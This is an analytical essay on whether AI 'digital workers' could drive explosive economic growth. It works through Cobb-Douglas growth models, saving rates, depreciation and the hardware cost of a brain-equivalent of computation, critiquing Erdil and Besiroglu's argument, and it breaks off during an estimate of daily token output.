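# AI workers and economic growth when capital is scarce: can copying labour sustain rapid growth during the shift from human to AI work?

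## Why a supply of AI workers could speed up growth

Economic growth is the yearly rise in the total value of the goods and services an economy produces. In rich countries, output per person grows slowly and very steadily, by about 2% a year, a pace the United States has kept for 150 years (Jones 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*). Some economists and AI researchers think AI could speed up growth, partly for a reason that has little to do with new inventions. Investment can add machines to an economy but not people. If an AI system could do a person's whole job, companies could order more AI workers the way they order trucks, and the size of the workforce would depend on investment.

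Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) that a supply of AI workers might be enough to push world output growth above 30% a year for a while, even if other inputs run short later. Judging their argument mostly requires understanding what happens to output when the number of workers grows and nothing else does.

### Workers, machines and output

A production function is a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The one that matters here has two inputs. Labour (L) is the number of workers, and capital (K) is the machines, buildings and equipment they work with. Output (Y) is then

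$$Y = A\,L^{\alpha}K^{1-\alpha}$$

where A stands for productivity, meaning the technology and know-how that let the same workers and machines produce more. Economists call this the Cobb-Douglas form. The exponent α has a plain meaning. If firms compete, they pay each worker what one more worker would add to output, which in this formula is αY/L. Multiply by L workers and the total wage bill is αY. So α is the labour share, the part of output that goes to workers, and the remaining 1 − α goes to the owners of capital. In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu puts labour's share of world output at 65–70%, and the paper uses 0.7.

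If the workforce doubles while the amount of capital stays the same, output rises by a factor of 2^0.7, or about 1.6. Twice as many people share the same trucks, desks and factories, so output per worker falls by almost a fifth. A second doubling multiplies output by 1.6 again but takes twice as many recruits as the first, so each recruit adds less, a pattern called diminishing returns. Raising output tenfold with labour alone would take about 27 times as many workers. Doubling capital alone has a smaller effect, raising output by a factor of 1.23. Doubling both doubles output. The usual argument for this is that one could build a copy of an existing factory, staff it the same way and get the same output again.

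An accumulable input is one that people can increase by investing output in it. Machines qualify because a society can use part of this year's output to build more of them. Human workers don't, because parents decide how many children to have and children take a long time to grow up. In *The Duplicator* (2021), an essay on what would happen if people could copy themselves, Holden Karnofsky adds that since the demographic transition, when families began having fewer children as they grew richer, extra output has led to richer people and no longer to more people.

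This difference leads to slow growth. In an economy with a constant population and constant technology, suppose people invest the same share of output every year. While machines are scarce, each new one adds a lot to output. As they accumulate, each adds less, but wear and tear keeps rising in proportion to the stock, until all investment goes into replacing worn-out machines and growth stops. Rich countries keep growing past that point because their technology improves. In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek describe how developed countries have improved labour-augmenting technology, which makes each worker more productive, at about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution. Because capital accumulates along with output and labour doesn't, output per person ends up growing at the same rate as this technology.

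A digital worker is an AI system, with the computing hardware it runs on, that does the work of one average human worker. Like a machine, it is a form of capital. If people can invest in both digital workers and ordinary capital, they can double both inputs, which doubles output and the amount available to invest. Neither input becomes scarce relative to the other, so returns to investment don't diminish. Growth can continue at a constant rate without new technology, and that rate depends on how much people save and how much a digital worker costs to build.

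### What counts as explosive

A jump in output need not change how fast output grows afterwards. Besiroglu gives the example of a world whose population suddenly doubles while the growth rates of population and technology stay the same. Under the formula above, output would immediately rise 1.6-fold, climb gradually towards a twofold increase as investment supplied the added workers with machines, and then grow at its old rate. Economists call such a one-off rise a level effect, and a lasting increase in the growth rate a growth effect.

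People living through a large level effect may find it hard to tell from a growth effect. A tenfold rise in output over eight years means growth of about 33% a year. Over forty years, the same rise means about 6% a year, which is fast but has happened before.

Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive when world output in a year exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so a mere rebound from a disaster does not count. In the worked examples, the threshold is an instantaneous growth rate of 0.3, which compounds to about 35% over a year and doubles the economy every 2.3 years, compared with 23 years at 3% growth. Other authors use "explosive growth" to mean growth rates that rise without limit, a much stronger condition.

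The transition is the period in which digital workers go from a negligible to a dominant part of labour. Total labour can grow very slowly at first. If there are 100 human workers and one digital worker, and the number of digital workers doubles every year, total labour grows by 1% in the first year and by 39% in the seventh, when the digital workforce goes from 64 to 128.

### From Hanson's machines to the Duplicator

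Economists have worried about machines that replace workers since at least David Ricardo in 1821. The economist Robin Hanson was early to estimate how much such machines could speed up growth. He circulated the first version of his paper, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, in September 1998, and its abstract already has growth rising "by an order of magnitude or more" (Hanson 1998). Later authors cite the 2001 version.

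Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from a Cobb-Douglas function and lets labour be the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them. At first such machines cost too much and nobody builds any. Once they are cheap enough to earn as much as an ordinary computer does, investors build them as fast as demand for labour requires. His illustrative numbers give labour 25% of output, ordinary computers 2%, and all other capital (including education) 50%. The missing 23% keeps returns diminishing even when every listed input grows, much as a fixed factor such as land would. Population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1%, and computer prices halve every two years, a fall of about 34.7% a year in continuous terms. Before machine intelligence, growth is

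$$\frac{1\% + 0.25\times1.5\% + 0.02\times34.7\%}{1-0.50-0.02}\approx 4.3\%$$

and afterwards, when labour has joined computers as something people buy at falling prices, it is

$$\frac{1\% + 0.27\times34.7\%}{1-0.50-0.27}\approx 45\%.$$

World output then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. (Erdil and Besiroglu report Hanson's figure as 40%.) If people insist on human service for jobs worth 5% of output, the doubling time lengthens to 27 months, but output still grows about 31% a year.

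Nearly all of that speed comes from the falling price of computers. If the price stays constant, the second formula gives 1%/0.23, or 4.3%, which is the economy's initial growth rate. Hanson's model is therefore good evidence that machine labour would greatly speed up growth if it were cheap and kept getting cheaper, but weak evidence about the effect of copying workers at a constant cost. He also assumes that new machines of every kind appear instantly and never wear out, so his economy cannot run short of factories while the digital workforce expands.

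Karnofsky makes the argument with copied people instead of AI. He borrows the Duplicator, a copying machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, and asks what would happen to the economy if anyone could make an adult copy of themselves at some cost. He argues that this would speed up growth mostly through innovation, because more people have more ideas, ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. In his account, this feedback loop operated for most of history until the demographic transition broke it, and the Duplicator would restore it.

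Karnofsky gives a toy example in which 100 people produce 100 units a year, and copying a person costs ten units. Their ideas raise productivity by 5% in the first year, and they have more ideas as their numbers grow. Growth accelerates until the numbers are too large for his spreadsheet to display. Without the ideas, population and output would still each grow by 10% a year, because every 100 people produce enough to pay for ten copies. Erdil and Besiroglu later studied this remaining growth separately. The example overstates it, though, because Karnofsky's people need no machines to work with.

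### Three separate arguments for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu offer three routes to explosive growth, and critics of one often leave the others standing.

The research argument is a more formal version of Karnofsky's loop. Any number of people can use an idea at the same time, unlike a machine. If doubling all workers and machines doubles output, any improvement in technology from the extra researchers raises output further, and growth speeds up over time. This requires the returns to scale on accumulable inputs (1 if doubling them doubles output) and the returns to research to add up to more than 1. Erdil and Besiroglu take the returns to research as about 0.32, an estimate for the US economy, so the returns to scale on accumulable inputs need only exceed about 0.68. Besiroglu says in the interview that he finds this the most persuasive of the three arguments.

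The digital-worker argument leaves out research. It assumes that technology stays fixed and that doubling inputs exactly doubles output. Growth is fast because people can invest in labour, and it stays at one high rate without accelerating. The argument is appealing because it requires no superhuman intelligence, no scientific breakthroughs after the first one and, unlike Hanson's model, no further fall in hardware prices. However, the paper presenting the calculation does not strongly endorse it, because it involves many simplifications.

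The surge argument concerns a level effect. If AI makes most tasks very cheap within a short period, output may jump so much that growth is explosive during the jump, even though humans keep doing some tasks permanently. Besiroglu calls it a kind of worst-case argument, and the paper rates it less robust than the other two.

Trammell and Korinek also find in their review that the effect on growth depends on which part of the economy AI automates. Automating production alone raises the growth rate dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, so long as machines can replicate themselves, while automating research alone has more ambiguous effects. This gives some support for treating the digital-worker argument as important in its own right, regardless of how Besiroglu ranks it against the research argument.

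### The claim

The claim under study appears in section 3.2 of Erdil and Besiroglu's paper, as part of a reply to an objection. The objection is that even an economy with unlimited AI labour needs inputs that investment cannot increase, or cannot increase quickly, and that these will stop growth from accelerating to explosive rates. Erdil and Besiroglu name land, energy and capital as the most likely of these inputs. They agree that something must eventually limit growth, and they estimate a 40% chance that it will do so too early for growth to become explosive. They base this estimate on a rough historical extrapolation. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the first farming societies, and one such bottleneck, population, appeared along the way.

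They reply that even if the objection is valid, accumulating digital workers "could still produce explosive growth for some time", because the economy would be moving from human to AI labour. This is one of their reasons for lowering the 40% to "unlikely", which means 10–33% on their scale.

The claim that a supply of AI workers could speed up growth for some time is modest in some ways. It describes a possibility, without specifying how long the faster growth would continue or requiring growth to last. In Trammell and Korinek's analysis of a fixed factor, growth does not last if a necessary input such as land is in fixed supply and technology does not improve, because accumulating machines can then raise output only up to a ceiling.

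But there is a gap in the reply. The digital-worker model that it relies on has factories and equipment growing in step with the digital workforce, and the objection covers worlds where they can't. A result for an economy with plenty of capital does not carry over automatically to one that is short of it. There, the arithmetic of the doubled workforce applies, and each doubling of labour brings 1.6 times the output at best. Whether that still adds up to 30% a year, and for how long, turns on a handful of assumptions:

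1. A digital worker can replace an average human in nearly every job, physical jobs included. Besiroglu mentions estimates that people could do around 30% of US work remotely, and he thinks automating only that much would not be enough for many of these arguments. Charles Jones expects "weak links", the tasks that machines do badly, to slow any acceleration. His analogy is that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, and nobody is 100 million times more productive. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, reach a similar view from a study of past automation.
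2. Digital workers are cheap to build, and stay cheap when everyone is buying them. Erdil and Besiroglu admit that their estimate ignores the effect of demand on hardware prices, and also the cost of robots.
3. Extra workers remain useful when machines are scarce. In the Cobb-Douglas form they always add something. If labour is a poorer substitute for capital than that form implies, a fixed stock of capital puts a ceiling on output however many workers arrive.
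4. Machines and buildings can grow at something like the pace of the digital workforce, or growth can stay explosive for a useful stretch while they lag.
5. Industry can supply chips and electricity fast enough, and there is land to put them on.
6. Somebody saves enough to pay for it all, and somebody wants the output. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), the central question is when the income from accumulable inputs provides enough saving to keep automation going. The demand side is awkward too. Doubling the population also doubles the number of customers, whereas digital workers leave the same humans to consume everything. Erdil and Besiroglu see "some kernel of truth" in this worry, and they expect it to make explosive growth significantly harder if AI does not speed up research.

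## Growth when workers can be built like machines

The digital-worker model of Erdil and Besiroglu, in which machines never run short, is the most favourable case for fast growth. It shows how fast output could rise if only saving and the price of a digital worker limited it, and how cheap a digital worker would have to be for growth to be that fast.

### Splitting investment between workers and machines

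The economy produces a single kind of good, which people can either consume or invest. Output is Y = AL^αK^(1−α) as before, and productivity A never changes. People save a share s of output each year. Out of that saving, a share x buys digital workers at c dollars each, and the rest buys ordinary capital. A fraction δ_L of the digital workers and a fraction δ_K of the capital wears out every year. The two stocks therefore change at the rates

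$$\frac{dL}{dt}=\frac{s\,x\,Y}{c}-\delta_L L,\qquad \frac{dK}{dt}=s(1-x)Y-\delta_K K.$$

Suppose at first that nothing wears out. The two stocks then end up growing at the same rate, g. If digital workers multiplied faster than machines, output would grow more slowly than the digital workforce, and purchases of new workers, which are a fixed share of output, would fall behind. So in the long run gL = sxY/c and gK = s(1−x)Y. Now raise the equation for workers to the power α, raise the equation for capital to the power 1−α, and multiply them. The left side becomes gL^αK^(1−α), which is gY/A. Output cancels, leaving

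$$g = A\,s\,c^{-\alpha}\,x^{\alpha}(1-x)^{1-\alpha}.$$

The number of human workers does not appear, because digital workers eventually swamp it.

Only the last two factors depend on x. Their product is largest where α/x = (1−α)/(1−x), which means x = α. With a labour share of 0.7, people should put 70 cents of every invested dollar into digital workers and 30 cents into everything else. The growth rate is then

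$$g = A\,s\,c^{-\alpha}\,\alpha^{\alpha}(1-\alpha)^{1-\alpha},$$

where the last two factors multiply to 0.543. Getting the split somewhat wrong costs little. An economy that divided its investment half and half would still grow at 92% of the maximum rate.

The idea of a best split predates this model. Prettner (2017), in *A Note on the Implications of Automation for Economic Growth*, added machines that substitute perfectly for human workers to a standard growth model. He found that growth could continue forever without technological progress, and that it would be fastest if one particular share of saving went to automation. Heer and Irmen (2019), in *Automation, Economic Growth, and the Labor Share*, replied that nobody can choose that share. Savers treat these machines and ordinary capital simply as ways to store wealth, so both must earn the same return. Heer and Irmen argue that overlooking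 this invalidates Prettner's main results.

The objection doesn't affect Erdil and Besiroglu's formula if both inputs wear out equally fast. A dollar of digital workers earns αY/(cL) and a dollar of capital earns (1−α)Y/K. These returns are equal exactly when digital workers make up a share α of the value of all assets, so savers seeking the highest return choose the split that maximises growth.

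### What a saving rate of 20% buys

To put numbers into the formula, Erdil and Besiroglu use the United States in 2019, with output of $20 trillion, 180 million workers and a capital stock of $70 trillion. Solving the production function for A gives about 2,337. (Their main table lists 165 million workers instead, which would allow a digital worker to cost about 9% more.) The growth rate is then roughly 1,262 × s × c^(−0.7), and it reaches 0.3 if

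$$c \le s^{10/7}\times \$150{,}000.$$

They put c at about $15,000, using an estimate of the computation a human brain performs and the price of AI chips. That is a tenth of $150,000, so s^(10/7) must be at least 0.1, which requires a saving rate s of at least 20%. As they point out, Western countries have saved at such rates, and several East Asian countries have saved much more.

Growth is fast when savings can buy more workers as well as more equipment. Suppose a hundred digital workers cost $1.5 million and, at the best split, have $643,000 worth of equipment. They produce about $3.25 million a year. Saving a fifth of that yields $649,000, of which $454,000 buys 30 more digital workers and $195,000 buys 30% more equipment. The next year, workers, equipment and output are all 30% larger, and the process repeats. Each dollar of assets yields $1.51 of output a year. In the United States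 in 2019, each dollar of capital yielded only 29 cents because human labour was scarce.

Each digital worker in the example has $6,400 of equipment, whereas an American worker in 2019 had about $389,000. Output per worker would be around $32,000 instead of $111,000. The fast-growing economy therefore consists of an enormous number of poorly equipped workers. The calculation assumes that the Cobb-Douglas form still holds when capital per worker is a sixtieth of the level at which Erdil and Besiroglu measured A. That assumption needs separate evidence, because data from an economy with abundant equipment are weak evidence about one with almost none.

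The economy is also a long way from that point, since spreading the existing American capital stock at $6,400 per worker would take nearly 11 billion digital workers. The formula gives the growth rate once the economy gets there. Until then, growth depends on how output responds while capital lags behind labour.

### Chips that last three years

Erdil and Besiroglu leave depreciation out of their main condition because they take it to be far below 30% a year. Yet their cost estimate assumes that a chip works for three years, and they note that the depreciation rate is roughly one divided by the useful life. At that rate, about a third of the digital workforce would wear out every year, which is more than the growth rate they are trying to reach.

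Putting wear back in changes the formula only slightly. Digital workers now have to grow by g and also make up for losses, so their purchases must cover (g + δ_L)L, and likewise for capital. The same multiplication as before gives

$$(g+\delta_L)^{\alpha}(g+\delta_K)^{1-\alpha}=A\,s\,c^{-\alpha}\,\alpha^{\alpha}(1-\alpha)^{1-\alpha}.$$

The best split is still x = α. Their own version subtracts an average of the two depreciation rates from g, which is exact only if the rates are equal. If c is $15,000, a third of chips wear out each year and other capital depreciates by 5% a year, explosive growth requires a saving rate of 35%. More than half of all spending on hardware would replace worn-out chips. If savers equalise returns after depreciation, as Heer and Irmen would insist, they buy slightly too many of the short-lived digital workers, and the required saving rate is 36%.

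At the original saving rate of 20%, growth would be at most about 9% a year, which is very fast by historical standards but far from explosive.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider this in a footnote. They calculate that if both inputs wore out at 30% a year, the saving rate would have to double to 40%, and they note that East Asian countries have saved that much. By their account the argument still holds, but it requires a saving rate that few rich countries reach.

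Assuming a three-year chip life may also be too harsh. Companies replace chips partly because newer ones do more for the same money, and that reason doesn't apply in a model where hardware never improves. The required saving rate would fall to 30% if chips lasted five years. It would also fall to 30% if chips worked at full strength for exactly three years and then failed, because most chips in a rapidly growing economy are new.

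The build cost matters more than any of these refinements, as the following calculations from the same formula show. The last column uses the three-year life and 5% wear on other capital.

| Build cost of a digital worker | Growth rate at 20% saving, no wear | Saving needed for a rate of 0.3, no wear | Saving needed for a rate of 0.3, with wear |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 0.65 | 9% | 16% |
| $15,000 | 0.30 | 20% | 35% |
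| $50,000 | 0.13 | 46% | 81% |
| $150,000 | 0.06 | 99% | impossible |

The bottom row is not far-fetched, since it corresponds to the higher-end estimate of the brain's computation that Erdil and Besiroglu mention. They agree that explosive growth looks unlikely in that case at current prices. But a saving rate of 20% is enough, even with wear, if a digital worker costs no more than about $6,700. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a halving of hardware prices every 2.5 years, and at that rate the cost would fall from $15,000 to $6,700 in about three years.

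Slow investment also makes rapid growth harder to reach, because money saved today may take years to become a working data centre. In an appendix, Erdil and Besiroglu let investment catch up with saving gradually, and find that a plausible delay cuts growth to about 62% of its rate without the delay. They conclude that this effect is small enough to ignore, given how uncertain the other inputs are. In the 20% case, though, the delay lowers the growth rate from 0.30 to 0.19, well below their threshold.

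They also seem to have inverted a fraction. In the appendix, a dollar of assets yields two thirds of a dollar of output a year, but their saving condition implies a dollar and a half. At that higher yield, delays start to matter after about eight months instead of eighteen. With an average delay of two years, the required saving rate at $15,000 per digital worker rises from 20% to 32% without wear and from 35% to 56% with it. No large economy is likely to save 56% of its output. Unless saving is very high, the case for explosive growth depends on digital workers costing only a few thousand dollars.

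### When firms start building digital workers

Output can grow very fast in this way because machines make more machines. Trammell and Korinek reduce the idea to its simplest form. Let machines replace human workers perfectly, so that output is the sum of what machines make and what humans make:

$$Y = aK + BH,$$

where H is the fixed number of human workers, B is what each of them produces, and a is the number of machines a machine can build in a year. If people save a share s of output, growth approaches s × a as machines accumulate, and the share of output going to human workers falls to zero. There is no other input to run short of. Trammell and Korinek conclude that growth is rapid unless saving is negligible or machines replicate slowly.

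The economy of digital workers and ordinary capital behaves exactly like this once it reaches the best mix. Its "machine" is a bundle with 70 cents of digital workers for every 30 cents of equipment. When c is $15,000, a is 1.51, which implies an annual return on investment of about 150% before wear. It is far from clear that people would keep saving the same share of their income at such returns.

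Why would firms build such workers to begin with? Trammell and Korinek answer this with a second model, in which the owners of capital can use it either as equipment or as robots that do a person's job. A dollar of extra equipment adds (1−α)Y/K to output. A dollar spent on artificial workers buys 1/c of a worker and adds αY/(cL). (Trammell and Korinek use α for capital's share, so their formula has the exponents the other way round.) Firms prefer to build workers once

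$$\frac{K}{L} > c\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

Firms start building artificial workers when existing workers have so much equipment that adding more would raise output little. With US figures from 2019, building them is worthwhile at any cost c below about $907,000. An average worker adds $78,000 a year to output, and a dollar invested in equipment adds 8.6 cents a year, so an artificial worker that replaces one person is worth buying at up to $78,000/0.086. If it lasts only three years, it has to earn back its price much faster, and the limit falls to about $211,000.

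Firms would therefore have reason to build digital workers long before they were cheap enough for explosive growth. At a saving rate of 20% and with a three-year life, digital workers costing $100,000 would be profitable, so firms would replace people with them. But the extra output would not finance enough new digital workers to outpace the losses. Output would rise to a higher level and then grow only through improvements in technology. For accumulation alone to sustain growth, the cost per digital worker would have to fall to between $20,000 and $30,000 or lower, depending on how savers divided their money. Growth would become explosive only below about $6,700. Large-scale replacement of workers with AI would therefore be weak evidence that explosive growth was coming.

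Trammell and Korinek add that digital workers don't have to get cheaper for firms to start building them. As technology improves, capital per worker and wages rise while the cost of a robot stays the same. If capital per worker grew by 2% a year, a robot that could do any job but cost $10 million would become worth building after about 120 years. They conclude that as long as such robots are possible at some price, rising wages will eventually make them profitable.

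Once firms do build artificial workers, output in the second model simplifies to a × (K + cH), where K now includes those workers and each human worker counts the same as c dollars of machinery. This applies immediately because the model assumes owners can turn equipment into robots and back at will. If the United States could convert its $70 trillion of capital into the best mix of equipment and digital workers, at $15,000 per digital worker, output would jump about 5.5-fold overnight. That sudden jump is unrealistic because existing capital such as office buildings can't be turned into chips, but the condition for when firms start building workers doesn't depend on this assumption.

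### What two inputs leave out

The simplest omission to deal with is research. Because A multiplies the whole growth formula, any improvement in technology raises the growth rate. If labour-augmenting technology improved at its historical pace of about 2% a year, A would rise by 1.4% a year and the growth rate would go from 0.30 to about 0.35 after ten years, which is a modest correction. Leaving out research is a serious omission only if digital workers also speed up research, in which case the estimate is too low.

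The assumption that a digital worker can stand in for a human one-for-one works in the opposite direction. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, artificial labour is an imperfect substitute. Leaving aside the extra productivity that AI gives to human workers, total labour M is

$$M=\left[(1-\beta)H^{\rho}+\beta N^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho},$$

where N is the amount of artificial labour, β is the share of tasks that AI performs, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily one kind of labour replaces the other. When N is very large, M is close to β^(1/ρ) × N. If β and ρ are both one half, each digital worker ends up counting as a quarter of a worker, which has the same effect on growth as a fourfold rise in c. At $15,000 and 20% saving, the growth rate without wear would be 0.11. So imperfect substitution of this kind slows growth without putting a ceiling on it.

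Tasks that only humans can do are harder to include in the price of a digital worker. A variant of Trammell and Korinek's model suggests how such tasks could slow consumption growth. In it, machines can build more machines without human help, but consumer goods still require human workers, who are combined with machines in a Cobb-Douglas production function. With capital's share at 0.3, a stock of machines growing at 30% a year would raise consumption by only 9% a year. Trammell and Korinek set the variant aside because the result depends on exactly that function, and if human workers were any harder to replace, machines alone could not keep consumption growing.

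Later models drop several of these simplifications at once. *GATE* (2025), an interactive simulation on the website of the research organisation Epoch AI, divides investment between computing hardware and research on better chips and software. The resulting computing power automates tasks step by step, rather than supplying complete workers. This is closer to how AI has developed, but the model makes more assumptions, so it is harder to tell which one produces a given growth figure.

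Robots and prices both affect growth by changing c, the average outlay per worker. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a price of about $100,000 for a state-of-the-art industrial robot of the kind used for spot welding, and expect wider use to lower it. If half of all digital workers needed one at today's price, c would rise from $15,000 to $65,000, and growth at a 20% saving rate would fall to about 0.11 even if nothing wore out.

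They also hold c constant no matter how many digital workers people order. In the American example, saving 20% of $20 trillion gives $4 trillion, and 70% of that would buy 187 million digital workers in the first year, more than the human workforce. An order that large would surely push up the price of chips until manufacturers built new factories, but the model can't represent this.

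## What an AI worker costs and how many can run today

Nobody sells a complete digital worker. The $15,000 build cost behind the growth rates above is an estimate of what the hardware would cost if software that could do a person's job already existed. Researchers have two ways to estimate how many AI workers a given amount of hardware could run. One is to compare a chip's speed with an estimate of how much computation the human brain does. The other is to compare the amount of text AI systems produce with the amount a person thinks through in a working day. The two estimates can differ by a factor of 60 for the same hardware.

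### The price of a brain's worth of computation

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition, and manufacturers rate chips by how many they perform per second. Erdil and Besiroglu take their figure for the brain's computing power from a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith, whose best guess was 10^15 FLOP per second. Any such figure is rough, because the brain doesn't do arithmetic as a chip does. Researchers can count the connections between neurons and measure how often signals cross them, but they have to judge how many operations each signal counts as.

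At that rate, a brain performs about 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that a dollar of hardware performs 2 × 10^18 FLOP a year, so

$$c=\frac{3\times10^{22}}{2\times10^{18}}=\$15{,}000.$$

An AI worker costs this much only if its software uses computation as efficiently as a brain does. Erdil and Besiroglu state this condition, but elsewhere in the paper they expect the first AI systems that can replace people to need substantially more computation than a brain, and later ones to need less. If the first systems needed 10^16 FLOP per second, the higher-end figure the two take from Carlsmith, c would be $150,000, and explosive growth would require practically all of the economy's output.

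The price of computation comes from a footnote about the H100, a chip that Nvidia released in 2022. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that it costs $30,000, performs 4,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers (a low-precision format common in AI), runs at 40% of capacity for three years and uses $30,000 worth of energy. The chip would then perform about 5 × 10^22 FLOP a year. Dividing that by $60,000 gives 8.4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, not 2 × 10^18, and a digital worker would cost about $37,500.

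The $15,000 figure may come from dividing the chip's entire three-year output by $60,000, which gives 2.5 × 10^18 operations per dollar. If so, it is roughly the cost of one year of a digital worker's time, but the growth model needs the cost of building a worker that lasts three years. At a saving rate of 20%, raising the cost from $15,000 to $37,500 lowers the growth rate without wear from 0.30 to 0.16.

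Two other assumptions in the footnote are doubtful, but their effects nearly cancel out. The energy bill looks far too high. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips. Running at 2,000 watts for three years would cost about $5,300 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The chip's speed also looks too high. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the H100, and the footnote's 4,000 is probably Nvidia's rating for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros. With the lower speed and no energy bill, a digital worker costs about $37,900, almost exactly what the footnote's own figures imply.

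Another correction, which Erdil and Besiroglu don't make, would also strengthen the argument. They include the cost of running a digital worker every second of the year, but someone with a 40-hour week works only about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours. Hardware that delivers 10^15 FLOP per second in actual use (a brain-equivalent, for short) could therefore do the work of about 4.4 employees if there were enough to do at all hours. That would reduce the cost per employee replaced from $37,900 to about $8,700.

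### Chip prices since the paper

Computation has become much cheaper since then. Epoch AI estimates that, after inflation, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more computing performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36–66%. At 8-bit precision and 40% use, that works out to about $36,000 of chips per brain-equivalent in early 2023 and $14,000 at the end of 2025. So the $15,000 figure was too low when Erdil and Besiroglu published it, but it was close to the estimated cost by the end of 2025.

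It is hard to say how long prices will keep falling this fast. Performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI finds a doubling about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. Part of that gain came from AI developers using less precise numbers, going from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and they have little room to go lower. Precision also affects the brain comparison, since 10^15 operations a second doesn't specify how precise each operation must be. If 4 bits are enough, the $14,000 figure halves.

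Market prices also include profit. In the growth model, c is the output that people give up to make a worker, but part of what Nvidia charges for a chip is profit that its shareholders can reinvest. Google pays manufacturing partners directly to make its own chips. Epoch AI's figures imply a cost of about $5,600 per brain-equivalent at the price Google pays for one of these chips, the TPU v6e. That may be closer to c than a figure based on Nvidia's prices, though it still includes the partners' margins and leaves out Google's design costs.

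On the other hand, chips also need servers, networks, cooling and buildings. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle at $35 billion, for computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s. That is $50,000 per H100-equivalent (hardware with the 8-bit speed of one H100), or $63,000 per brain-equivalent at 40% use. Some of this is arguably ordinary capital, which the model counts separately. But the model includes only $6,400 of ordinary capital for each $15,000 worker, which can't cover much of a data centre's cost.

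| Basis of the estimate | Cost per brain-equivalent | Cost per employee replaced, if the hardware works at all hours |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu's main text | $15,000 | $3,400 |
| Their footnote, with its energy bill | $37,500 | $8,600 |
| H100 at its lower speed, no energy | $37,900 | $8,700 |
| Average chip bought in late 2025 | $14,000 | $3,300 |
| Entire data centre | $63,000 | $14,000 |
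| Average chip in late 2025, brain at 10^16 | $143,000 | $33,000 |

At late-2025 prices, chips meet the $6,700 limit for explosive growth at a 20% saving rate only if each one replaces several employees or the maker's profit is excluded from the cost. A whole data centre exceeds the limit even when it runs around the clock, though by no more than about a factor of two.

Most of these hardware figures come from Epoch AI, where Erdil and Besiroglu worked when they wrote their paper. The figures are hard to check independently because chip companies don't consistently disclose sales. Epoch AI says its 90% intervals mostly span a factor of about two, which is small compared with the uncertainty about how much computation the brain does.

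### Software progress and training

Better software can reduce c even if chips never improve. Trammell and Korinek cite a review by Eth and Davidson, who estimate that the computation needed for many AI capabilities has roughly halved each year. Combined with the 49% annual improvement in chips, this would cut the cost of a given capability to about a third each year. Suppose the first complete digital workers needed 10^16 FLOP per second and cost $143,000 each. At that pace, the price would fall below $6,700 in about three years, compared with almost eight if only chips improved.

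If the high estimate of the brain's computation is right, it might therefore only delay explosive growth. But the estimates of software progress are for tasks that some system could already do. Developers often find ways to reduce computation by studying a working system, which they can't do for a complete digital worker until one exists.

Erdil and Besiroglu give other reasons why c could be lower. Developers can spread the cost of training one AI system over a huge number of copies, whereas every human has to learn separately. They can also pick the most productive system for a given amount of computation and copy only that one. And there is no sign that software progress will stop at the human brain's efficiency, since the human brain itself improved on those of earlier species.

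So far, developers' training costs have added a lot to the cost of each digital worker. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI used only about 44% of its chips to run models and the rest for training and experiments. Counting all of its chips, not just those that run models, would make each digital worker about 2.3 times as expensive. This overhead will shrink only if the number of chips running models grows faster than the number used for everything else.

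### Robots for physical work

AI workers need robots to do physical work. Erdil and Besiroglu leave open what robots that could do most physical jobs would cost, and say it could be more or less than the cost of computation. The $100,000 welding robot they cite is a poor guide because its price dates from 2015 and it repeats a few movements in a fixed place. A robot that could clean a hotel room would need far more dexterity, but manufacturers might also make far more of them, which could lower the price.

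Suppose 70% of digital workers each needed a $100,000 robot, in line with the estimate that people could do only about 30% of US work remotely. The average cost per digital worker would rise from $14,000 to $84,000, and growth at a 20% saving rate would fall to about 9% a year, even if the robots and chips never wore out. If they could work all day and night, the cost would be about $19,000 per employee replaced and growth would be about 25% a year. A robot's working hours may therefore matter as much as its price, but many physical jobs, such as serving lunch, have to be done at particular times.

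### Counting workers by their tokens

We can learn little about the AI systems people use from estimates of the brain's computation. In 2025, Epoch AI tried to use tokens to estimate how many digital workers OpenAI could run on tasks that AI could already do. Tokens are the pieces of text that language models read and write, and they average about three quarters of an English word.

Epoch AI first estimated how many tokens OpenAI's model GPT-5 produced. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, enough for roughly 10^25 FLOP a day at realistic levels of use. Each token took about 100–600 billion FLOP, which implies 10–100 trillion tokens a day. Usage data gave a similar result. ChatGPT sent around 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for companies using the model through their own software, comes to 20 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's median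 estimate was 19 trillion tokens a day.

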